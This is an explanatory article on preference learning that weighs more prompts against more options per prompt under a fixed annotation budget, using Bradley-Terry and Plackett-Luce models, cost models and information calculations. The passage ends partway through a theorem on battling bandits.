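# More prompts or more options per prompt: dividing a fixed annotation budget in preference learning

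## The choice between more prompts and more options

Preference learning trains language models on human judgements of which answer is better. An annotator reads a question and two or more answers written by a model, then picks the best answer or ranks them all. Developers collect thousands or millions of these judgements. With a fixed budget, they have to choose between covering many questions with two answers each or fewer questions with four answers each.

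In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) consider three ways to divide a budget of 48,000 labelled responses: 24,000 questions with two responses each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. Annotators label the same number of responses under each plan, but they make different numbers of judgements and may spend different numbers of hours, so a budget needs to specify which of these it counts.

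### From judgements to a trained model

A prompt is a question or instruction, such as "Explain compound interest to a twelve-year-old", and an option is one candidate response shown to the annotator. There are n distinct prompts and K options per prompt. A comparison is one human judgement of which of two options is better. Given four options, the annotator can either pick the best one, which gives winner feedback, or rank all four, which gives a full ranking. A full ranking of K options implies K(K-1)/2 pairwise preferences, which is 1 when K is 2, 6 when K is 4, and 36 when K is 9.

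Annotators compare answers because grading them one at a time is harder. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues noted that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute score.

Developers use the judgements to train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The reward model can score responses no human has read. In best-of-n sampling, its simplest use, the language model generates n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract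 a penalty from the score when the language model becomes too different from its original version, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what the annotators judged.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. It still needs prompts, options and comparisons, so researchers must still decide how to divide the budget between more prompts and more options per prompt.

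### What a comparison fixes and what it leaves open

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one option to another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. If options A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose one explanation of compound interest has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1. For a difference of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the first. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed choice. Here it is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first explanation and 1.31 if they picked the second, so an unexpected choice changes the model more than an expected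 one.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. For options in ranked order from 1 to K,

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

If a third explanation has a reward of 0, the explanation with reward 2 comes first with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 67%. The explanation with reward 1 then beats the one with reward 0 with probability 73%. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these two factors, about 49%, while the exact reverse has a probability of about 2%. With winner feedback, the annotator picks only the best option, so only the first factor applies. With two options, the product has just one factor and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

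Both formulas depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. If the two rewards in the first example were 12 and 11 instead of 2 and 1, the preference probability would still be 73%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, states the general result that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward model could therefore put every answer about compound interest near 100 and every answer about poetry near -100, and still fit the judgements perfectly. Showing the annotator nine options per prompt would not reveal this, and neither would adding prompts, because each new prompt has its own unknown reward level.

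This gap is mostly harmless for the uses above. Best-of-n sampling only ranks responses to the same prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt have the same best policy under the penalised reinforcement learning objective. Developers set the overall zero by convention. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI's researchers shifted the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

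DPO turns the same property to advantage. Under the penalised objective, the best language model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by a constant β, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solve this relation for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

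Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained model, π_ref the starting model and Z the rescaling factor. Z is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's reward from the other's. This leaves a preference probability written in terms of the language model alone, which can be trained by ordinary maximum likelihood on the chosen and rejected responses.

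### The intuition on each side

One argument for more prompts is that a reward model will have to score answers to prompts that nobody labelled, and what makes an answer better varies with the question. A twelve-year-old needs a short account of compound interest with an example, while an accountant may want the formula and the exceptions. A model trained only on requests like the twelve-year-old's may learn to prefer short answers in general. Labelling nine options for the twelve-year-old's prompt will not correct this, but one comparison on the accountant's prompt might begin to.

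Two responses to a prompt may differ so plainly that the model learns little new from the annotator's choice. A set of four is more likely to include two good responses that differ subtly, which is the intuition Song and colleagues give for longer rankings. Extra options also save labour, since the annotator reads the prompt only once however many options follow.

Human judgement is also least reliable when differences are subtle, which weakens the first of those arguments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs again, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the researchers found the "slightly better" judgements inconsistent enough to exclude them when testing models.

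*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, gives similar evidence at a larger scale. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the company's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they had rated one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they had rated it negligibly better or were unsure. Extra options may therefore be less useful than their number suggests if they mostly add near-ties.

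### What developers chose

Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators four options and asked for the best. They explained that more options let a person "amortize the cost of reading and understanding the prompt". They trained the reward model on the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula and counted each choice among four as a single comparison. By that count, 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a model to continue a story in a positive or descriptive style, and the summarisation models used 60,000. Choosing consistently was hard, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, compared with 25% for random picking.

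To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, OpenAI raised the number of options per prompt. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model's 33,000 training prompts imply between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise preferences. However, pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate judgements.

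Meta made the opposite choice a year later. Its annotators each wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. *Llama 2* explains that this format was chosen to "maximize the diversity of collected prompts" and leaves other formats to future work. Meta drew the two responses from different versions of the model, at varying levels of randomness, and asked annotators how strongly they preferred their choice, on a four-step scale from significantly better to negligibly better or unsure. This rating captures some of the detail that a simple choice between two options leaves out. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, slightly more than InstructGPT's prompts could have yielded even if every ranking had contained nine options.

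The type of task explains part of the disagreement. In an earlier OpenAI summarisation dataset, which Meta tabulated alongside its own, prompts averaged 336 tokens (word fragments) and responses 35. In Meta's data, prompts averaged 31 tokens and responses 234. Someone who has just read a long post can judge two more short summaries with little extra reading. Someone choosing between chat replies spends most of the reading time on the replies, and Meta's annotators had written the prompts themselves. Still, none of the stated reasons rests on an experiment that tried both splits on the same budget, and as late as 2024 Song and colleagues wrote that a straightforward comparison was missing.

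### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The more recent datasets and model reports considered here most often use two options per prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 samples, each with two responses from different models. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. NVIDIA thus collected more than 120,000 judgements on about 40,000 pairs. It used the repeated judgements to make each label more reliable, though some of that effort could have gone to new prompts or extra options.

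MultiPref, another public dataset, has 10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts, with four annotations per pair, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another. The average prompt therefore appears in about two separate comparisons, although an annotator sees only two options in each.

Long responses are a practical reason to show only two options per prompt. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators compared research reports side by side. Their instructions encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair, and at least three people judged each pair, so each one took half an hour or more of human time. Reading the query once instead of twice would save almost none of that time. The chatbot-memory study also used two options, with a five-point scale and 821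 usable judgements.

Meta returned to four options for a different purpose. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) wanted data that would show how preferences differ between people and countries. For their Community Alignment dataset, annotators in five countries made 233,319 comparisons, each time picking a favourite from four candidates. They describe candidate sets as "typically at most four" and argue that a set must contain something a person wants, or the data will never show that preference. Four near-copies would not meet this requirement, so for the opening turn of each conversation they had a model write three deliberately different responses and added its ordinary answer as the fourth.

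Reports on finished models are less clear about how many options human annotators saw. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) complained in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that reports on leading models stressed the quality of preference data but gave "little to no details" about it. Few of the five model reports from 2025 and 2026 considered here state the number of options outright.

For NVIDIA's models, readers can largely infer the number of options per prompt from the training data. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples and part of a collection of 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual reward models, describes those votes as pairwise. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses Nemotron 3 Nano's data mixture. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists 82,000 preference pairs, some of them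 in-house. Readers can misinterpret larger numbers in such reports. For example, Nemotron 3 Nano generated 16 responses per prompt during reinforcement learning, which does not indicate how many options a human judged.

K can't be inferred from the number of training pairs either. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, gives between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs for its DPO runs, but the chosen and rejected responses in a pair could be the only two candidates for a prompt or the best and worst of many. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, describes human annotators ranking "several" candidate responses, starting from a reward model's suggested ranking, but does not give the number of candidates.

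## What a prompt, an option and a comparison cost

A buyer can fix an annotation budget in labelled responses, separate comparisons, ranking tasks or annotator time. With two options per prompt, the first three differ only by a constant factor, since each prompt means two responses, one comparison and one task. Adding a third option changes these ratios, so budgets fixed in different units are no longer equivalent.

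### Four ways to count

Song and colleagues' 48,000 is the number of labelled responses, nK. This unit suits tasks such as grading, where an annotator handles each response once. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowdworkers grade 1,000 responses on a scale from 1 to 7, with four people per response. The unit also suits plans that generate many responses but show the annotator only a few. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, generated eight responses to each prompt but labelled only one pair, because they judged it too costly to have an expert read and rank all eight. Their budget therefore includes two responses per prompt, not eight.

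When a contract pays for each pair judged, a fixed budget buys a fixed number of comparisons. Extra options then become expensive quickly, because judging every pair among K responses takes K(K-1)/2 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues generated five responses to each instruction, which makes ten possible pairs.

A labelling company may instead treat the whole set as one job. Ziegler and colleagues sent Scale AI a prompt with four options as a single request and got one choice back. Some theoretical work, such as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's (2023) *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, also counts one ranking of K responses as one sample, so a prompt with nine options uses no more of the budget than a prompt with two. This count leaves out the extra reading that longer rankings require, so a result in their favour does not show that the extra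 reading is worthwhile.

When annotators are paid by the hour, a fixed budget buys a fixed amount of their time. Bansal and colleagues paid $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 2,000 pairwise judgements and 4,000 single-response grades. If the whole sum went on wages, each judgement or grade took about 33 seconds on average. The responses were short, averaging just under 50 words.

The table shows how many prompts a budget of 36,000 covers in each unit. The last row assumes one minute to read a prompt and 30 seconds for each response.

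| What the 36,000 counts | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responses | 18,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Separate comparisons, every pair judged | 36,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Ranking tasks | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Minutes of annotator time | 18,000 | 12,000 | about 6,500 |

Two studies with the same fixed budget of 36,000 can differ by a factor of 36 in how many nine-option prompts they allow, if one counts prompts and the other counts pairwise comparisons. Nine options form 36 pairs, so the second study can cover only 1,000 prompts if it compares every pair.

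All four units leave out some of the cost. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer each of 5% of their queries to measure agreement, so every 100 queries produced 120 labels. Their reported totals include those repeats but not the quality-control questions or the work of people they rejected, and they warn that in a short project this overhead can easily exceed the cost of the labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports discarding 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and similar problems. If all 972 were paid for, each usable judgement cost 18% more than the nominal price.

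### A fixed cost and a cost per option

The simplest model of annotator time gives each prompt a fixed cost a, for reading and understanding the question, and each option a cost b, for reading the response and judging it:

$$T(K) = a + bK$$

A budget of B hours then covers B/(a + bK) prompts. The time per labelled response is a/K + b, so adding options divides the fixed time a among more responses but never reduces the time per response below b. Going from two options to four multiplies the time per prompt by (a + 4b)/(a + 2b). This ratio is close to 1 if the prompt takes nearly all the time and close to 2 if it takes almost none.

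Text lengths give a rough idea of a and b. If reading time is proportional to length, Meta's average lengths for OpenAI's summarisation data imply that showing four summaries instead of two adds 17% to the time, and showing nine adds 60%. In Meta's own chat data, four options take 94% longer than two, and nine take more than four times as long. Extra options therefore add little reading time for summaries of long documents, but in chat they take almost as long to read as the same number of options on a new prompt.

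When a question is hard, the fixed time an annotator spends on a prompt can be longer than the prompt's length suggests. Someone judging answers to a one-sentence tax question may need ten minutes to work out the right answer, and can then check each response against it in one minute. Two responses would take 12 minutes and four would take 14.

AI judges have fixed costs too. Bansal and colleagues paid about 0.6 cents per query to have GPT-3.5-Turbo grade one response and about 0.65 cents to have it compare two. Each query also included guidelines and worked examples, which were probably longer than the short responses.

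Measured times for human judgements vary widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot responses, averaging 56 to 57 seconds per judgement, excluding pauses longer than 30 seconds. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to compare two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. Comparing a pair of the research reports described in the previous section took 10 to 15 minutes. None of these studies varied the number of options, so their timings aren't enough to estimate a and b separately.

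The two timing studies show that an annotator who has already read the responses can sometimes add more information in little extra time. In the text-span study, annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, which raised the time per pair by only 9%, to 455 seconds. The researchers used the marks to build about ten training pairs per task instead of one, although most of those pairs were synthetic. In the *PERSONAJUDGE* study, however, spoken explanations added 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to a judgement that had taken less than one minute.

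### How an annotator produces a ranking

An annotator can rank four options without comparing all six pairs. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and then A beats C. A is first and C is above D, so only B's place is unknown. The annotator compares B with C. If B wins, the order is A, B, C, D after four comparisons. If B loses, a fifth comparison, between B and D, completes the order. The annotator never needs to compare A with D, because A beat C and C beat D.

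Fully ranking four options takes at least five pairwise comparisons in the worst case. Four options have 4! = 24 possible orders, and each comparison has two outcomes, so four comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 orders, while five can distinguish up to 32. In general, sorting K options takes at least log₂(K!) comparisons, rounded up, in the worst case. Finding only the best option takes K-1 comparisons, since every other option has to lose at least once.

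| Options | Comparisons to find the best | Minimum to guarantee a full ranking | Derived pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 13 | 21 |
| 9 | 8 | 19 | 36 |

An annotator who ranks nine responses efficiently therefore makes 19 comparisons and infers the other 17 pairs. The next section discusses how much a reward model learns from those inferred pairs.

The inference works only if preferences are consistent. If an annotator would choose A over B, B over C and C over A in separate comparisons, a ranking has to drop one of those judgements, and the data won't show that it was dropped. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found more of these cycles between language models in pooled public votes from Chatbot Arena than sampling noise would explain. A standard reward model can't learn a cycle even from separate pairs, because it gives each option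 a single score, but the buyer can at least detect the cycle in those pairs.

People rarely sort as methodically as the minimum assumes. *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring* (2018), a paper on collecting risk judgements from experts, notes that experts can spot the most and least risky items in a set at a glance, without deliberating over the rest. Naming the best and the worst settles five of the six pairs among four options, and 15 of the 36 pairs among nine.

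Asking for a ranking can also reduce the number of options the annotator must view. In simulated driving and lunar-landing tasks, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared full rankings with choices of a single favourite, using 25 queries for each. The algorithm learned as much from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five. If viewing takes most of the annotator's time, ranking three options is the more efficient choice.

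### The hotel-ranking study

Measuring a and b requires an experiment that varies the number of options. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports one run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers dragged listings for unnamed New York hotels into order of preference. Each listing gave only a guest rating, a price per night and the travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport.

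In the first experiment, 202 workers fully ranked nine sets of two to ten hotels. The fitted average time was 5.33 seconds per hotel, with no fixed time per set. In the second, 206 workers always saw ten hotels but ranked only their top k, with k from 1 to 10. That took 32.25 seconds plus 1.38 seconds for each place ranked. Workers received $0.30 each and spent 341.5 seconds on average, which comes to $3.16 an hour. At that wage, a full ranking cost $0.0047 per hotel, and a top-k ranking of ten hotels cost $0.028 plus $0.0012 for each place ranked.

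The second formula gives 34 seconds for naming the favourite among ten hotels and 46 seconds for ranking all ten. Zhao and colleagues suggest that workers read every listing and form their preferences whichever question they are asked, so recording the full order adds little time. They conclude that, for a fixed number of hotels on the screen, a full ranking is likely to be the most cost-effective question. The low pay doesn't affect this comparison, because a higher wage would raise the price of every question in proportion.

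The first formula is more relevant to how many options to show. With no fixed time added, five separate pairs and one ranking of ten options each take about 53 seconds. The pairs yield five preferences, while the ranking implies 45, although these overlap. Collecting all 45 as separate pairs would take eight minutes.

Zhao and colleagues then simulated spending $0.90, enough for 19 rankings of ten or about 95 pairs. At each step, a program chose the question expected to yield the most information per dollar. With one standard criterion, which minimises overall uncertainty about the preference model, the program almost always chose full rankings. With the researchers' own criterion, which concentrates on the least certain pair, it chose more rankings than pairs in the early stages. It rarely asked for a single favourite among ten under any of the criteria.

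These simulations favour long rankings in two ways. The simulated people answered according to the Plackett-Luce model, so they never tired or became careless in the lower half of a list. All the questions also concerned the same ten items, so the buyer could not spend the money on new prompts, which is the main alternative to longer rankings in preference learning.

### From hotel listings to long answers

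Comparing two long responses in the text-span study took 39 times as long as the fitted time for comparing two hotels. The hotel finding most likely to hold for long responses is that ranking all the options takes little more time than picking the best one, once the annotator has read them all. The time per option is less likely to stay constant, because an annotator comparing hotels can see forty numbers at once, while one comparing four essays has to remember the first or go back to it.

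Adding a term for comparisons to the time model captures this:

$$T(K) = a + rK + c\,C(K)$$

Here r is the time to read a response, C(K) is the number of comparisons and c is the time each one takes. Suppose the prompt takes 30 seconds to read and each response takes 60. If each comparison takes 5 seconds, the total time per response falls from 78 seconds with two options to 74 with four, and is still 74 with nine. If each comparison takes 20 seconds because the annotator has to reread, the time per response rises from 85 seconds to 93 and then 106, as the extra comparisons add more time than reading the prompt once saves.

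The hotel data can't show where that happens. Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line for simplicity, although earlier researchers had argued for a quadratic function, so their formula would not reveal a gradual rise in the time per hotel.

### Fatigue and noise as the list grows

Besides taking time, longer lists may make people less careful. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) models this by assuming that a person properly attends to each item with probability pₙ, where n is the number of items on the screen. Judging three items together succeeds with probability p₃³. Judging two, then comparing the winner with the third, requires attention to two items on each of two screens and succeeds with probability p₂⁴. If p₂ and p₃ were equal, judging all three together would be more accurate. But if p₃ is 0.85, the sequence of pairs is more accurate once p₂ exceeds about 0.89. The paper relies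 on earlier evidence that people attend better to pairs, but its model leaves open how much better they attend to pairs of AI responses.

Xing points out that a choice may look random because two responses are equally good or because the annotator missed the difference between them, and that a standard reward model treats both cases alike. In his analysis, learning depends on how much attended information each label carries, not on the number of labels. Nine hurried rankings may therefore be worth less than one would expect from the number of pairs derived from them.

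Longer lists also contain closer calls when the responses come from the same source, because adding more of them narrows the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. In the chatbot-memory study's small repeat test, participants kept to a "much better" choice 73.9% of the time and to a "slightly better" one 58.6%. They always saw two options, so the result concerns close calls, not fatigue.

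Agreement rates are a poor measure of fatigue, because they fall as the number of options K grows, even when annotators are just as careful. Ziegler and colleagues found that two of Scale's labellers picked the same favourite out of four 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement on pairs, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. A gap of about this size can arise even when annotators' judgement is equally noisy in both tasks. If four responses have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two annotators who both follow the Plackett-Luce model would agree on 72% of randomly chosen pairs but on the best of four only 48% of the time.

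A fairer test keeps the pair the same and changes how many other options appear with it. *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?* (2026) did this with AI judges. The study started with 266 sets of six images that people had ranked, cut each down to smaller sets, and measured the judges' accuracy on the same 266 pairs. Going from two images to six lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 5.6 to 16.5 percentage points under four of the six methods tested. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.9 to 6.6 points. The other two methods reused scores given to single images, so their accuracy could not change. The paper presents the drops as descriptive and does not test their significance. People did not rank the smaller sets, so the experiment does not show whether human accuracy falls in the same way.

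A common rule of thumb is to compare no more than seven options at a time. It comes from research on short-term memory rather than on annotating model responses, so it is better treated as a maximum than as a target. The hotel workers managed ten listings, but each had only four numbers. For answers several hundred words long, the practical limit is probably well below seven.

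## How much a ranking of several options reveals

Ranking four responses gives six derived pairs, but a reward model learns less from them than from six separate comparisons because the pairs share errors. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) gives an equivalent description of the Plackett-Luce model in which a person perceives each option's value as its true reward plus a random error, then sorts the options by perceived value. Each option gets one error per ranking, which affects every pair containing that option. If an annotator overlooks a mistake in response B, then B may rank above A, C and D, and three of the six pairs reflect that one oversight. With separate comparisons, the annotator has a new chance to notice the mistake each time.

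*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots from rankings, says that splitting a ranking into pairs, the usual practice, keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure. To decide whether extra options are worth their cost, a buyer needs to know how many independent comparisons a ranking replaces.

### Measuring the information in a choice

Fisher information is the standard statistical measure of how much data reveals about an unknown number. It is high when a small change in that number would noticeably change the probability of the data. Suppose a response's reward is θ times the number of worked examples it contains, where θ measures how much annotators value examples. If two responses contain one example each, the choice between them reveals nothing about θ, because the annotator has a 50% chance of picking either one whatever θ is. If one response contains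 an extra example, the choice is informative, because the chance that the annotator picks that response rises from 50% to 73% as θ goes from 0 to 1.

For a comparison between responses with x₁ and x₂ examples, the Fisher information about θ is

$$I = p(1-p)(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first. The factor p(1-p) peaks at 0.25 when the two are equally good. It falls to about 0.05 when p is 95%, since a nearly certain choice reveals little.

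Information from independent comparisons adds up. The standard error of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than one divided by the square root of the total information (the Cramér-Rao bound). If θ is close to 0, 400 comparisons between responses that differ by one example provide 100 units of information, so the standard error is at least 0.1. Lowering that limit to 0.05 takes 1,600 comparisons.

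### Full rankings and single choices

When an annotator picks a favourite from more than two options, the information about θ equals the variance of x among the options, weighted by how likely the annotator is to pick each one. If the rewards are nearly equal, the annotator picks each of m options with probability about 1/m. Let σ² be the variance of x across all the responses a language model might write to a prompt. The variance of m sampled responses around their own mean is (1 - 1/m)σ² on average, so comparing two responses gives about σ²/2 of information and picking the best of four gives about 3σ²/4.

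An annotator who ranks K options makes K-1 such choices, first from K options, then from K-1, and so on down to two. With nearly equal rewards, removing the favourite doesn't change how varied the remaining options typically are, so the information from each choice can simply be added:

$$I(K) = \sigma^2 \sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) = \sigma^2 (K - H_K), \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}$$

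Dividing the information in a response by σ²/2, the amount from one comparison, gives the number of effective comparisons. A full ranking of K options gives 2(K - H_K). Winner feedback includes only the first choice, so it gives 2(1 - 1/K). In a ranking of four options, choosing the favourite is worth 1.5 comparisons, choosing the runner-up 1.33, and ordering the last two 1, for a total of 3.83.

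| Options | Derived pairs | Effective comparisons, full ranking | Effective comparisons, winner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.78 |

A full ranking of nine options gives about as much information as 12 independent pairwise comparisons, a third of the 36 pairs that can be derived from it. If the annotator picks only the best option, that choice gives less information than two independent comparisons, however many options the annotator sees.

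These figures are an original calculation from the Plackett-Luce formula, not a published result. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that responses to every prompt are equally varied, and that the noise in each judgement is independent. The number of features doesn't affect the ratios. Zhu and colleagues give the formula for many features, which weights the differences between each pair of options not yet ranked by the probabilities of choosing them.

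The figures also assume that the options have nearly equal rewards. When four options have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same method shows that a full ranking gives as much information about the overall scale of the rewards as about 4.5 comparisons of random pairs from the set. Naming the favourite gives as much as about 2.0 comparisons. Rankings do better here because many of the random pairs have a predictable winner. The near-equal figures are therefore a reasonable guide for typical sets, but they aren't upper limits.

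By this measure, InstructGPT's rankings provided between about 130,000 and 410,000 effective comparisons, depending on how many responses each ranking contained. Meta's 1.4 million separate comparisons for Llama 2 therefore carried at least three times as much information, although the two datasets can look similar in size when every pair derived from a ranking is counted.

In the hotel study's first experiment, one ranking of ten hotels took as long as five separate pairs but was worth 14.1 effective comparisons. In the second, ranking all ten hotels took only 12 seconds longer than naming a favourite. The full ranking raised the information from 1.8 effective comparisons to 14.1, provided that people ranked the lower places as carefully as the top one.

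### One budget in three units

Each cell in the next table shows how many effective comparisons a budget of 12,000 yields, and how many prompts they cover, with two, three or four options per prompt. The first two rows assume full rankings, and the last assumes that annotators judge every pair separately.

| What the 12,000 counts | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responses | 6,000 on 6,000 prompts | 9,333 on 4,000 prompts | 11,500 on 3,000 prompts |
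| Ranking tasks | 12,000 on 12,000 prompts | 28,000 on 12,000 prompts | 46,000 on 12,000 prompts |
| Separate comparisons | 12,000 on 12,000 prompts | 12,000 on 4,000 prompts | 12,000 on 2,000 prompts |

The better split depends on the unit used to measure the budget. If the number of ranking tasks is fixed, four options provide nearly four times as much information as two, because the additional responses don't count against the budget. If the number of labelled responses is fixed, four options still provide almost twice as much, though on half as many prompts. If the number of separate comparisons is fixed, the extra options add no information and reduce the number of prompts from 12,000 to 2,000. Even this result may overstate the information from larger sets, because an annotator who misread a response in one comparison may remember the misreading in the next, so the noise isn't always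 independent.

Annotator time falls between the first two rows if reading a prompt takes one minute and each response takes 30 seconds. At that rate, 12,000 minutes yield 6,000 effective comparisons with two options, 11,200 with three and about 15,300 with four. Ranking has this advantage only if the annotator reads each response once and then orders the set quickly. The advantage disappears if the time goes into comparing responses. An annotator who needs five pairwise comparisons to order four responses produces 3.83 effective comparisons, while five separate pairs would provide five.

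The pattern in the first row reverses when annotators pick only the best response. With 12,000 labelled responses, this gives 6,000 effective comparisons from pairs, 5,333 from sets of three and 4,500 from sets of four. Showing four options and asking only for the best is a poor use of labelled responses, though it can still make sense when a long prompt takes up most of the annotator's time. Ziegler and colleagues' 60,000 choices among four gave about 90,000 effective comparisons, while full rankings of the same sets would have given 230,000.

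The gain per labelled response is also limited. A pair provides half an effective comparison per response, a ranking of four provides 0.96 and a ranking of nine provides 1.37. The figure stays below 2 for rankings of any length, so with a fixed number of labelled responses, full rankings provide less than four times the information from pairs. Rankings of four already provide nearly twice as much as pairs, if annotators take as much care with the longer lists.

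These counts weight a comparison on a new prompt the same as one on a familiar prompt. The table therefore measures information about features that matter for every prompt, and leaves out anything a reward model can learn only by seeing more kinds of prompt.

### Sets of two to nine in a risk-scoring simulation

A simulation from outside language modelling varied the set size while keeping the number of labelled items fixed. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring*, researchers at Ernst & Young wanted experts to judge which bank customers posed the highest risk of money laundering. They simulated 188 customer profiles with known risk scores and divided them into sets, and a simulated expert picked the most and least risky profile in each. Every profile appeared once per questionnaire, so a questionnaire contained 94 pairs or 47 sets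 of four. The researchers averaged each profile's results over many questionnaires, converted the average into an estimated score, and compared that with the true score.

Sets of two had the largest error. The researchers explained that naming both the most and the least risky member of a pair gives the same information twice. Sets of three or more had errors similar to one another, lowest at four and five, and the researchers chose four for their real questionnaires.

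Their formula suggests why even larger sets didn't help. An exactly average customer has a 25% chance of being the most or least risky in a random set of four, but less than a 1% chance in a set of nine. In large sets, customers near the middle are almost never picked, so their scores are hard to tell apart. A full ranking would avoid this problem because it gives every option a place.

The result agrees with the first row of the budget table, but the simulated expert made no mistakes. The researchers also had to know the overall distribution of risk scores to use the method. The experiment therefore shows how much information the question format can collect, but it doesn't test how well people answer such questions.

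The robot-training simulations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* fit the calculation less exactly. Rankings of three options did as well as choices of the best of five, whereas the calculation for options with near-equal rewards gives 2.33 effective comparisons for the ranking and 1.6 for the choice. But the study's algorithm selected its own queries, so the options weren't random draws with similar rewards.

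### Finding the best items in a fixed pool

Formal theorems support the small value of winner feedback. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied an algorithm that must find a nearly best item in a pool of N. In each round it chooses k items and sees a noisy favourite, drawn from the Plackett-Luce model. With probability at least 1 - δ, it must return an item that would beat the true best with probability above ½ - ε. Saha and Gopalan proved that this takes a number of rounds of the order of

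$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

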